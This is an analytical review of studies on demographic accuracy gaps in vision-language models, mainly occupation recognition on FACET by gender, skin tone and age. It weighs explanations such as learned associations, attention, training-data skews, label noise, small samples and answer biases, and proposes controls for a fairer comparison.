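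The two explanations are compatible if a learned association changes what a model attends to. A model that has recognized a man might attend less to his scrubs, and make an error because it didn't use that evidence. The training data would then be the cause of the error, through its effect on attention.

Alzahrani and colleagues found some support for this in the counting test. In two models, they measured how much attention the final position, which produces the answer, gave to the parts to be counted. Attention was 35% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL (8B), and 20% higher in Gemma 3 (4B). But in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, most of which involved reading text in images, models attended to the relevant region whether or not they were right. Perhaps models attend less to the relevant region when they already expect a particular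 answer.

Differences between the images could also produce this result. Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of images with a part added. An image with a missing leg has less to attend to than one with an extra leg, so attention might be lower in the images that models get wrong even if it doesn't affect the answer.

Alzahrani and colleagues therefore also increased the attention on the relevant parts, which raised accuracy on the altered images by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. This is an optimistic estimate, because they tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best, and it is still small compared with the 42-point drop that the altered images caused. The association may affect the answer partly through attention, but most of its effect probably occurs some other way. Stronger changes to attention might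 recover more of the lost accuracy, since the method adjusted at most a tenth of the attention heads.

### Objects, backgrounds and colors

Associations can also involve a person's surroundings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rest of a photograph reveals about gender. They trained classifiers to predict gender from one feature at a time. The data had equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right half the time. On FACET, the classifiers were 71% accurate with a list of the objects in the picture, 62% with the background alone and 57% with a version of the picture so small that little more than its colors remained. With lighting alone, they did no better than chance. The list of objects can include clothes such as skirts, so the 71% doesn't come only from a person's surroundings.

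They then edited these features and asked models whether the person was selfish, for example, or could become a nurse. Their measure of gender bias is the share of photographs of men for which the model answers "yes", minus the same share for women. They report how much each edit changed it:

change = 100 × |original bias − new bias| / |original bias|

The table gives this change in percent for the weakest and strongest edits of the FACET photographs. The weakest object edit blacks out 10% of the objects, and the strongest blacks out 30%.

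| Model | Hue shifted | Brightness changed | Objects masked | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 2, 7 | 1, 2 | 19, 55 | 24, 12 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 0, 7 | 0, 2 | 11, 14 | 8, 25 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 6, 14 | 2, 6 | 41, 69 | 104, 178 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 (7B) | 3, 7 | 4, 7 | 36, 61 | 63, 53 |
| EAGLE (8B) | 0, 13 | 4, 1 | 1, 9 | 20, 16 |

Editing objects and backgrounds, which predict gender best, changed the bias most, and editing brightness hardly changed it. Learned associations would produce this pattern, but it is weak. Across all the models and four sets of photographs, the correlation between how well a feature predicts gender and how much editing it changed the bias was only 0.31.

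The formula also ignores direction, so we can't tell whether hiding objects made a model more or less biased. If the objects caused the bias, hiding them should reduce it. The percentages can also be large because the original bias was small. For example, a gap that grows from 0.010 to 0.028 has changed by 180%. Some results look unstable, too. For Qwen2-VL, masking 10%, 20% and 30% of the objects changed the bias by 41%, 2% and 69%.

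These results don't measure accuracy, because a photograph can't show whether someone could become a nurse. Ji and colleagues' cropped photographs also contain much less background. The results are still relevant because they show that a model's tendency to answer "yes" for men or women can depend on things other than the person's face.

An older study, *Women also Snowboard* (2018), found the same kind of association working in the opposite direction. Captioning models inferred a person's gender from the setting. For example, a model might write "man" because the picture included a laptop, even though the only person was a woman. The study's remedy, Equalizer, added two training goals, which were low confidence about gender when a mask hid the person and high confidence when the person was visible. The model trained with both goals made the fewest gender mistakes.

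Equalizer, like *ViD*, suits questions about a person's gender. A method for helping models recognize the nurses they miss would instead have to push attention towards the scrubs, although both methods would try to stop a model from answering by association.

### Skews in the training data

Question-and-answer datasets contain associations of this kind. *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) examined five commonly used training datasets. In all five, questions that mentioned men were about twice as common as questions that mentioned women.

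The answers in VQA 2.0, the standard dataset at the time, differed as well. "Skateboarding" was the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. Even after adjusting for the larger number of questions about men, it was almost seven times as common for men. This skew fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that every model they tested on FACET missed female skateboarders more often than male ones. "Blonde" was about four times as common an answer for women as for men. The answers "White" and "Caucasian" appeared about 3.5 times as often as "Black" and "African".

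Models can exploit such patterns without using the picture. In the first version of the same dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "what sport", so a model could do fairly well on those questions by always answering "tennis".

Making models bigger doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models, focusing on spurious cues, which are features that go with the answer in the training data but don't make it true.

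In one test, Sarridis and colleagues asked the model a neutral question, whether a celebrity has blonde hair, with gender as the spurious cue. In a second, the model had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where both the background and an extra object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could mislead it. For each test, they recorded the accuracy for the group the model did worst on. With hair color, that was usually blonde men, the rarest combination of hair color and gender.

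The table gives the rank correlation between a model's score and either its size or the size of its training data. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger models, or models trained on more data, always did better.

| | General object recognition | Blonde hair, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When models differed only in size, the larger one was better at recognizing objects in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. Its accuracy in the worst group was lower by an average of 0.6 points for hair color and 4.2 points for cars, but individual comparisons varied widely, with very large gains as well as very large drops. In the full set of models, larger ones did better on cars mainly when the background and the extra object pointed to the right answer. Larger models may be better at using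 context, which helps only when the context isn't misleading.

Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on the training data, especially how carefully the images were selected. Models trained on one selected dataset averaged 79% accuracy on the worst-scoring group of car images, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the 25-point difference to selection alone, but the averages come from models with different designs. The advantage almost disappeared on the test that involves gender, where models trained on the two datasets scored 78.0% and 77.7%.

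OpenAI's original CLIP data, which trained the encoder that LLaVA starts from, ranked 15th of 19 datasets on both tests. The dataset's average includes some old and weak models, so LLaVA's own encoder could be better than that average. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, and none of the tests concerned occupations. But the result for blonde men closely resembles the one for male nurses, because the models did worst on an uncommon combination even though neither blonde people nor men are rare.

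### Does under-representation predict which group does worse?

Gender gaps don't fit the simplest explanation based on training data, which is that models do worse on groups that appear less often in that data. COCO, the photo collection behind the question-and-answer datasets that Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia examined, has more than twice as many pictures of men as of women. Under this explanation, training on such data should make models worse at recognizing women in every occupation, but the models in Wu and colleagues' study recognized female nurses and dancers better than male ones.

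This explanation doesn't fit the skin-tone results well either. COCO has about nine times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, but the average skin-tone gaps in FACET shrank to little or nothing when each occupation counted equally. The comparison is rough because COCO is a small part of these models' training data, but one might have expected such a large imbalance to produce a clearer gap.

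Counting combinations works better, since male nurses and female guitarists are both uncommon. But a rare combination could reduce accuracy for two reasons. A model that has seen few male nurses may not have learned what they typically wear. Or it may have learned that men are seldom nurses, which makes it less likely to identify a man as a nurse even when it recognizes his uniform.

Adding photographs of male nurses would help with the first problem more than with the second. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pictures of women, 900 of them nurses, and 20,000 pictures of men, 100 of them nurses. A woman in this set is 18 times as likely as a man to be a nurse (9% against 0.5%). Adding 800 pictures of male nurses gives the model 900 examples of each. But only 4.3% of the men are then nurses, compared with 9% of the women, so gender still predicts who is a nurse. To remove the association,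 the share of nurses has to be the same among men and women.

A model can also be less accurate for a group that the training data represent fairly. In their work on text-only models, Cabello and colleagues give the example of people with dyslexia, whose spelling varies more than other people's. A model may make more mistakes with their writing even if it has seen plenty of it, because it has more variation to learn. The same could be true of male nurses if their clothes vary more than those of female nurses.

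Researchers could test these ideas on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images in which researchers have already labelled the people. They could count how often men and women appear in each occupation and check whether the counts predict the model's recall on FACET. If recall for male nurses depends on how many male nurses are in the training data, that number should predict it on its own. If recall depends on the learned association between gender and occupation, the difference between the share of men who are nurses and the share of women who are nurses should better predict the gap in recall between male and female nurses.

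### Associations between words

Ji and colleagues looked for associations in the language model alone, without a picture. They gave it the name of an occupation, such as "nurse", and took the resulting vector h_n from an intermediate layer. They did the same for each sensitive term, such as "male" or "female", to get a vector h_s. The text sensitivity of an occupation to a term is

sensitivity = 1 − cos(h_n, h_n − h_s)

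where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula subtracts the term from the occupation and checks how much the direction changes. A large change gives a high value, and Ji and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards that term.

For gender, the results look like familiar stereotypes. Across the models, "nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" lean towards "female", while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" lean towards "male". Where these occupations are among those with a model's largest accuracy gaps, the gaps run in the same directions. This supports the association explanation, though Ji and colleagues don't report whether occupations with a stronger lean have larger gaps.

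The results for age and skin tone don't vary with the occupation in this way. In both 7-billion-parameter models, "young" has the highest value of the three age terms for all 12 occupations listed, including farmer, teacher and electrician. In both versions of LLaVA-1.5, "dark" has the highest value of the three skin-tone terms for all 12 occupations, followed by "light" and then "medium". These are some of the values for the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

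| Occupation | Light | Medium | Dark | Dark − light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.312 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.027 |
| Waiter | 0.334 | 0.314 | 0.351 | 0.017 |
| Hairdresser | 0.385 | 0.365 | 0.413 | 0.027 |
| Farmer | 0.372 | 0.360 | 0.404 | 0.032 |

The measure more likely reflects something about the word "dark" itself than an association of dark skin with judges, waiters and farmers alike. In this model, the score for "dark" exceeds the score for "light" by an average of 0.026 over the 12 occupations, and every occupation is within 0.01 of that average, so very little of the difference could come from associations with particular occupations.

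The formula itself could produce this pattern, because it depends on the length of the term's vector as well as its direction. Suppose two terms each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with an occupation. If the first term's vector is 0.8 times as long as the occupation's, its sensitivity is 0.32. If the second term's vector is 1.25 times as long, its sensitivity is 0.60. A term with a long vector would therefore get high values for almost every occupation, unless the researchers first scaled all the vectors to the same length. Subtracting each term's average over all the occupations would remove most of this effect and make the gender results easier to trust.

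### Do associations and accuracy gaps move together?

*Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) checked whether associations and accuracy gaps go together in three older families of models (LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP).

To measure associations, the researchers hid the gender words in image captions and had the models fill them in. A model amplifies a bias if its guesses link gender with particular objects more strongly than the data do. The researchers then trained the models further for tasks such as answering questions about images, measured bias again, and compared accuracy on questions that mention men, women or people of unstated gender. Bias before this further training didn't predict bias after it, and neither reliably predicted the accuracy gaps.

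They also tried to weaken the associations by giving the models an extra round of training before the second stage, using captions that increasingly left out gender. For example, "A woman walking her dog" became "A person walking their dog". On VQA 2.0, this narrowed the accuracy gaps in most of the models and left overall accuracy about the same. The paper is inconsistent about LXMERT. One passage lists it as an exception with slightly wider gaps, but another reports a reduction of 4.5 points for one version.

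The two findings support different conclusions. If changing the gender words in the captions narrows the gaps, something the models learned from those words probably contributed to them. But if associations cause the gaps, a measure of association ought to predict them. This measure covers only links between gender words and 100 common nouns, and a model's accuracy could depend on other associations. The extra training may also have narrowed the gaps for a different reason. For one version of LXMERT, most of the improvement in overall accuracy came from training longer, whether or not the captions were neutral.

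The gaps in this study aren't quite the same as those in FACET, because the questions about men differed from the questions about women. For example, people might ask what a man is riding and what color a woman's umbrella is, and one question may be harder than the other. This difference in difficulty can't explain a change in the gap after the extra training, since the test questions stayed the same. But most of the results come from a single training run, and the gaps often vary between runs.

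This makes it risky to infer an accuracy gap from associations between words, including those that Ji and colleagues found for gender. A more direct test would train two copies of the same model on pictures of people at work, one with the usual gender imbalance among nurses and one in which the same share of men and women are nurses. If the association causes the gap, the second copy should miss fewer male nurses and mistake fewer female doctors for nurses.

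## Could the images, labels or question wording explain the gaps?

The way researchers test the models explains a good part of the gaps by skin tone and age, but less of the gender gaps within occupations. Much of the overall skin-tone gap in FACET probably comes from differences in the mix of occupations between groups, and some of the age gaps depend on one or two photographs. The gender gaps are measured on larger groups and remain when the models are asked a different question. They could still partly reflect photographs in which the occupation is harder to see, or a tendency to answer "yes" more often for one gender, because the main studies controlled for neither.

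### Are some groups harder to see?

A model will miss more nurses in one group if their photographs are darker, smaller or partly blocked. FACET has labels for lighting and visibility. Gustafson and colleagues report that annotators marked 80% of people as well lit, 22% as dimly lit and 3% as underexposed, with some people in more than one category. They marked the torso as visible for 73% of people and the face for 30%, and they marked 15% of people as only minimally visible.

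These are totals for the whole dataset, so they don't show whether men and women, or people with light and dark skin, differ. But the published files include each person's labels, so anyone can compare the groups. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used FACET's skin-tone and lighting labels to study object detectors. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report matching their groups on lighting, visibility or size.

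Some indirect evidence suggests that the people in FACET are about equally easy to see. Gustafson and colleagues ran a standard detector, which only has to draw a box around each person. With a lenient standard for the box, it found 97.8% of men and 97.9% of women, and between 98.0% and 98.5% of each age group. For skin tone, the figure fell from 98.4% for the lightest of the ten tones to 96.5% for the darkest. This 1.9-point difference is real but small compared with GPT-4o's 13-point skin-tone gap on the list question. However, finding a person is much easier than recognizing an occupation, so a detector could do well on photographs in which a badge or a tool is too dark to make out.

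The person's size in the photograph probably matters more for occupations. Someone who fills 5% of a photograph covers about 29 of LLaVA's 576 patches, and a stethoscope may not fill even one. Ji and colleagues cropped each photograph to the person's bounding box, which makes everyone about the same size but can't add detail missing from the original.

The crops may also remove some of the visual evidence of a person's occupation. When FACET's annotators were being trained, they often drew boxes that included objects such as a guitar, and their supervisors taught them to fit the boxes tightly around the person. A crop can therefore cut off the neck of a guitar or the end of a tool. If men in some occupation hold their tools at arm's length more often than women do, cropping will remove more of the evidence from images of men.

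Clothes can also vary between groups. Gustafson and colleagues note that many of the doctors and nurses wear more protective equipment than they would have before the COVID-19 pandemic. Gowns and masks can hide their scrubs and faces.

Researchers could also use the visibility labels to test the attention explanation without editing any images. If a man's face draws the model's attention away from his scrubs, the gap between male and female nurses should be smaller in photographs where the face isn't visible. The test would be imperfect, because photographs without a visible face probably differ in other ways.

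### Judging skin tone, age and occupation by eye

The annotators' labels for skin tone in FACET are deliberately imprecise, and each person has about 2.7 different tones marked on average. Wu and colleagues call tones 1 to 3 light, 4 to 6 medium and 7 to 10 dark, so they had to assign many people with marks in more than one group to a single group. They left 1,113 of their 5,481 people out of the skin-tone groups because the tone was unknown.

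Random errors in these labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each group then contains some members of the other. The effect is largest for small groups. FACET has about 27,000 people labelled middle-aged and 3,000 labelled older. If about 2% of the middle-aged people (540) were mislabelled as older, they would make up 18% of the people labelled older. A real gap of 10 points between the two groups would then look like about 8 points.

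Labeling errors can also create a gap if they are more common in difficult photographs. For instance, poor light can make skin look darker and the occupation harder to recognize. In an invented example, a test has 1,000 people with light skin and 200 with dark skin, and a fifth of each group is in dim light. Whatever their skin tone, the model recognizes the occupations of 80% of people in good light and 60% in dim light, so its recall is 0.76 for both groups.

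If annotators label a quarter of the light-skinned people in dim photographs as dark-skinned, 50 difficult photographs move from one group to the other. Recall becomes 0.77 for people labelled light and 0.73 for people labelled dark, a 4-point gap that skin tone did not cause.

The occupation labels also depend on appearance. Someone in scrubs may be a doctor or a nurse, and an annotator who isn't sure may be more likely to choose "nurse" for a woman. A model with the same bias would then be scored as correct even if she is a doctor. Recall measures agreement with the annotators, which is the same as accuracy only if they are right. When annotators gave someone two classes, Gustafson and colleagues accept either as correct, but Wu and colleagues don't say whether they do.

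Comparing the mistakes of different models can reveal a problem with the labels. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* describes its accuracy for race as agreement with FairFace's labels, and accepts that some are ambiguous. But one model classified 63% to 84% of Latino Hispanic and Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, while another tended to classify the same groups as Indian or white. Faulty labels would have affected both models in the same way, so they can't explain such different errors.

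This check doesn't rule out the labels as a cause of the gap for nurses, because all nine models that Wu and colleagues tested missed male nurses more often than female ones. Shared errors could come from similar training data, the labels or the photographs.

Guitarists are a better case because a guitar leaves little doubt about the right label, yet every model missed women more often than men. On the list question, some of these errors may be harmless, since a woman who sings while playing could reasonably be labeled "singer". That explanation doesn't apply to the yes/no question, where GPT-4o's gap was still 14 points, compared with 17 on the list question.

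Research on facial expressions has found a mixture of causes. *Faces or Models?* (2026) compared five models that classify expressions, and all of them were less accurate on older faces than on young ones. Their classifications also matched less often for older faces, which suggests that those pictures are harder to classify. But the size of the accuracy gap varied a lot between models tested on the same faces, so the pictures can't fully explain it.

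### The mix of occupations

The mix of occupations can reverse a gap as well as create one, as in this invented example.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are laborers | 20% | 75% |
| Share who are guitarists | 80% | 25% |
| Recall for laborers | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Recall for guitarists | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Overall recall | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The model recognizes dark-skinned people more often in both occupations, but its overall recall for them is 15 points lower because most of them have the occupation that is harder for it to recognize.

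FACET has a milder version of this imbalance. In the 13 classes that Wu and colleagues used, laborers account for about 32% of the people with the four darkest tones but only 11% of those with the three lightest. These percentages count a person once for each tone an annotator chose, and they include group photographs, which Wu and colleagues left out. Laborers also seem hard to recognize. When Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP, its recall was between 49% and 62% for laborers, depending on their age, and between 66% and 80% for guitarists.

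The remedy is to compute the gap in each occupation and then average the gaps, with the same weights for both groups:

adjusted gap = Σ w_c × (recall for light skin in class c − recall for dark skin in class c)

where the weights w_c add up to 1. With equal weights, GPT-4o's skin-tone gap on the list question disappears, but an average near zero can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. In the results of Wu and colleagues for eight models, some occupations have a consistent pattern. In the table, a positive number means higher recall for light skin.

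| Class | List question | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Laborer | −0.06 to +0.01 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
| Craftsman | −0.15 to −0.04 | −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Guitarist | +0.04 to +0.17 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
| Dancer | +0.05 to +0.38 | +0.02 to +0.42 |
| Retailer | −0.18 to +0.09 | +0.01 to +0.19 |

All eight models recognized dark-skinned craftsmen more often than light-skinned ones, and light-skinned guitarists and dancers more often than dark-skinned ones, whichever question they were asked. This looks like the pattern for gender, where the group the models do worse on also depends on the occupation. A learned association between skin tone and manual work could explain the skin-tone pattern, but the evidence is much weaker than for gender because all the models were tested on the same few photographs.

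The age gap changes in a similar way. CLIP did worst on old people overall in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Gustafson and colleagues compared age groups within each occupation, using a wider range of classes, and found that CLIP had its lowest recall for young people in four of the five classes with the largest gaps. For sellers, recall was 58% for young people and 86% for older ones.

### How much could be chance?

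The 95% margin of error for a gap between two groups is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the recall in each group and n is the number of photographs. For GPT-4o's skin-tone gap of 0.129 on the list question, the margin is about 0.056. Nearly all of that comes from the smaller group, the 325 people with dark skin, so adding more photographs of light-skinned people would hardly reduce it.

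The groups are far smaller within each occupation. If about a third of the 325 dark-skinned people are laborers, as the FACET totals suggest, the other 12 occupations average about 18 dark-skinned people each. Recall measured on 18 people has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. Most of the gaps in the table above are smaller than that, so they are convincing only as far as the pattern holds in new photographs.

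The 29 older security guards in Yasser and colleagues' study of CLIP are another example. The model's recall for them was 44.8%, with a margin of error of about 18 points (1.96 × √(0.448 × 0.552/29)), so the true figure could be from 27% to 63%. That whole range is far below the figure for young guards, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Gustafson and colleagues compare two groups within an occupation only if each has at least 50 photographs, which would rule out the older guards. Even this minimum is lenient, because with 50 photographs in each group and recall around 0.5, the margin of error on the gap is about 20 percentage points.

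Some of the published age gaps are based on very few images. Among people labelled older, FACET has only one skateboarder, two gymnasts and five students. Wu and colleagues report age gaps of 93 to 100 points for skateboarders, but the accuracy for older skateboarders is based on a single photograph, which all eight models got wrong.

Small groups also make the evidence for the attention explanation less reliable. Ji and colleagues list a 2.8-point skin-tone gap for horsemen, but FACET has at most 97 horsemen with any of the four darkest tones. If accuracy is around 95%, the margin of error for a group of that size is more than 4 points. When researchers test 51 occupations at the 5% significance level, they can also expect two or three to show a significant gap even if none has a real one.

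### Models that prefer "yes" or "unknown"

The correct answer to the yes/no question was always "yes", so a model's recall depends partly on its tendency to answer "yes". Wu and colleagues report all the answers for three models.

| Model | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 5,164 | 311 | 6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (34B) | 4,547 | 103 | 831 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4,443 | 240 | 798 |

LLaVA-1.5 had the highest recall of the three, but it may answer "yes" to nearly everything. Gemini's most common error was declining to answer, which accounts for 77% of the people it was counted as missing. Declining may be sensible when the photograph is unclear, and companies may also train their models to be careful about judging people from their appearance, so declining isn't the same as failing to recognize an occupation.

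If a model is more cautious about one group, its lower recall for that group looks like worse recognition. Gemini's recall was 0.826 for men and 0.775 for women. Wu and colleagues don't report "unknown" answers separately by gender, but if Gemini answered "no" about 4% of the time for both, it would have answered "unknown" for 13% of the men and 18% of the women. Caution would then explain the entire 5-point gap.

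Readiness to say "yes" causes a similar problem, and detecting it requires questions whose right answer is "no". Researchers could ask whether there is a nurse in photographs of cooks, doctors and laborers, and count the false alarms. A standard measure from psychology combines the two rates:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling nurses from other people, however readily it says "yes". This example is invented.

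| | Recall | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.75 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.125 | 2.4 |

The model misses more male nurses, but it also mistakes more women for nurses. It tells nurses from other people equally well in both groups, as measured by d′, but labels women as nurses on less evidence. If its false-alarm rate for women were 0.04, as it is for men, d′ would be 3.0 for women and 2.4 for men, and the gap would reflect a real difference in recognition.

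A model that has learned to associate women with nursing would likely label women as nurses on weaker evidence, so this kind of gap isn't harmless. But it would be a different fault from failing to attend to the scrubs, and would need a different remedy.

Gustafson and colleagues found that CLIP's recall for retailers was 17 points higher for women than for men, and its false-alarm rate was 3.8 points higher. The difference in false alarms could explain the gap in recall, even though it is much smaller. If the false-alarm rates were, say, 1.0% for men and 4.8% for women, and the recall rates 50% and 67%, d′ would be 2.3 for men and 2.1 for women, so CLIP would be no better at recognizing female retailers than male ones.

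*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* has the same problem. One of the models it tested almost always answered "yes" to questions that described the photograph correctly. The model may have recognized what was in the photograph, or it may tend to answer "yes" whatever the photograph shows.

### What step-by-step prompting changes

Wu and colleagues tried to narrow the gender gap by having models first answer smaller questions about each photograph. GPT-4o wrote these questions for each occupation, such as whether a skateboard was visible. The model under test then received its own answers along with the original yes/no question. The table shows recall before and after this change for five of the nine models.

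| Model | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.806 → 0.873 | 0.697 → 0.801 | 0.109 → 0.072 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.826 → 0.841 | 0.775 → 0.795 | 0.051 → 0.046 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 0.822 → 0.955 | 0.741 → 0.936 | 0.081 → 0.019 |
| MiniCPM-V (8B) | 0.856 → 0.893 | 0.833 → 0.859 | 0.023 → 0.034 |
| ShareGPT4V (7B) | 0.918 → 0.871 | 0.899 → 0.837 | 0.019 → 0.033 |

The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in two, MiniCPM-V and the smaller ShareGPT4V. The increases were only about one percentage point, so they may be due to chance.

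The gap between GPT-4o's error rates for women and men shrank in percentage points, but not as a ratio. Before the change, it missed 30.3% of women and 19.4% of men, so it missed women 1.56 times as often. Afterwards it missed 19.9% and 12.8%, and the ratio was still 1.56. The larger LLaVA-1.5 also missed fewer people of both genders, but its ratio barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.42.

The results also can't show that the models recognized occupations better. Since "yes" was always right, anything that encouraged a model to agree would have raised recall. The smaller questions describe a typical skateboarder or gymnast, which may suggest the answer. The final prompt also tells the model to choose "the relatively correct option", which discourages "unknown". Of Gemini's 798 "unknown" answers, 326 became "yes", 252 became "no" and 220 stayed the same. Overall, its "yes" answers rose by only 92,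 while its "no" answers rose from 240 to 623.

In one example, the correction is debatable. When asked whether a person on a trapeze was a gymnast, GPT-4o first answered "unknown" because the activity could have been gymnastics or acrobatics. After the smaller questions, it answered "yes", which matched the label, but "unknown" seems just as reasonable.

### Changing the words of the question

GPT-4o's gender gap changed direction between the list and yes/no questions, so the form of a question can greatly affect the gap. Smaller changes in wording might matter too. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five models about 100 personality traits, using 5,010 photographs of faces. They worded each question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image [trait]?", "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?", and recorded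 the probability of "yes".

They found that the wording made a statistically significant difference to the probability of a "yes" answer, and they advise against judging a model's bias from a single version of a question. The advice is sensible, but their test doesn't quite show that wording affects the measured bias. Suppose one wording gives a "yes" probability of 0.60 for men and 0.50 for women, and another gives 0.40 and 0.30. The second wording lowers both probabilities by 0.20 but leaves the gap between men and women at 0.10. They would need to compare the gap itself across versions.

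Malik and colleagues propose the GRAS Bias Score, which combines results from the five question wordings. For each of gender, race, age and skin tone, it counts the traits that show a significant difference between groups under at least one wording, then averages the four counts. The five models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100.

These scores are hard to interpret. The paper describes 0 as the unbiased ideal, but each trait has five chances to pass a 5% test, so even an unbiased model would score about 23 if the tests were independent. With thousands of photographs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant, so a score of 98 doesn't mean that the differences are large. The questions also have no right answer, because nobody can see from a face whether someone is loyal. The study therefore provides evidence about unwarranted judgements, but it can't show how wording affects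 accuracy on nurses.

The occupation studies don't settle whether question wording explains the gaps. Wu and colleagues wrote a second version of their yes/no question, "Do you think the person in the image is a nurse?", but their main results use only the first. Ji and colleagues chose at random among ten wordings, which hides any effect of wording and adds noise in small groups. With 24 older nurses, each wording gets two or three photographs on average.

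The way researchers interpret the answers can matter as much as the question wording. On the list question, models often gave answers that didn't exactly match any of the 52 labels, so Wu and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to find the closest label. For MiniCPM-V, this raised overall accuracy from 49% with exact matching to 67%. They don't report whether the gaps between groups changed, but the 18-point increase is larger than most of the gaps they found.

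### Bias or inability?

A gap can also be misleading if the model can't do the task. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities* that tests of bias often measure other weaknesses, such as poor spatial reasoning. They used photographs of a man and a woman, one of whom has a particular occupation. To choose between two captions such as "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient", the model must work out which person is the doctor.

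CLIP could do the parts of this task separately. Its image features matched the word "woman" or "man" to the right person 94% of the time. They matched the occupation alone to the right person 77% of the time when that person was a man and 63% when that person was a woman. But with the full captions, CLIP chose correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Darur and colleagues then added a hint about where the person was, such as "the doctor on the left". The gap is the accuracy for men minus the accuracy for women.

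| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with hint | Gap | Gap with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.38 | 0.48 | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| OpenCLIP (400M) | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| PaliGemma | 0.44 | 0.36 | +0.01 | −0.26 |

They conclude that the usual test overestimates CLIP's gender bias. The results show that the gap is unstable, but not which value is right. The hint made BLIP-2 and PaliGemma less accurate, so it can't have made the task easier for them. For CLIP, drawing a red circle around the person worked better than the written hint and raised accuracy to 0.58, but the gap was still −0.33.

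The gap in this test is really a measure of an answer habit. There are equal numbers of men and women, and every answer is either "his" or "her", so

gap = 2 × (share of "his" answers) − 1

Without a hint, CLIP chose "his" for 20% of the men and 43% of the women, or 31.5% overall, so the accuracy gap (men minus women) was −0.37. A model that couldn't see the images would have the same gap if it also chose "his" 31.5% of the time. A preference for one word affects answers most when the model has little other information, so a change in the gap may only reflect a change in how well the model can do the task.

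A comparison of occupation recognition across genders should first check that the model can recognize the occupation, such as nursing, in photographs that people find easy. If the model misses many male and female nurses in those photographs, a gap in accuracy between them provides little evidence about how gender affects the model's answers.

### Controls for a fair comparison

For a sound comparison, researchers would take one occupation at a time and match photographs of men and women on lighting, visibility and how large the person appears. FACET's labels and boxes are enough for this matching, but they don't record how clearly each photograph shows the occupation. People would have to rate that, preferably with the faces covered so that gender influences their ratings less. Where annotators gave someone two classes, either should count as correct.

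Each model would answer several wordings of the question about people who have the occupation and people who don't. Researchers would report the number of "yes", "no" and "unknown" answers for each group and wording, with margins of error. They would use the same occupation weights for every group when combining results across occupations.

Matching leaves fewer photographs to compare. FACET has 322 male nurses and 535 female ones, and with recall around 0.8, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 5.5 points. If only half of the men had a comparable woman, the margin would rise to about 9 points. That smaller sample would still be enough to easily confirm or rule out GPT-4o's 34-point gap for nurses on the list question, but its 12-point gap on the yes/no question would be only just distinguishable from zero.
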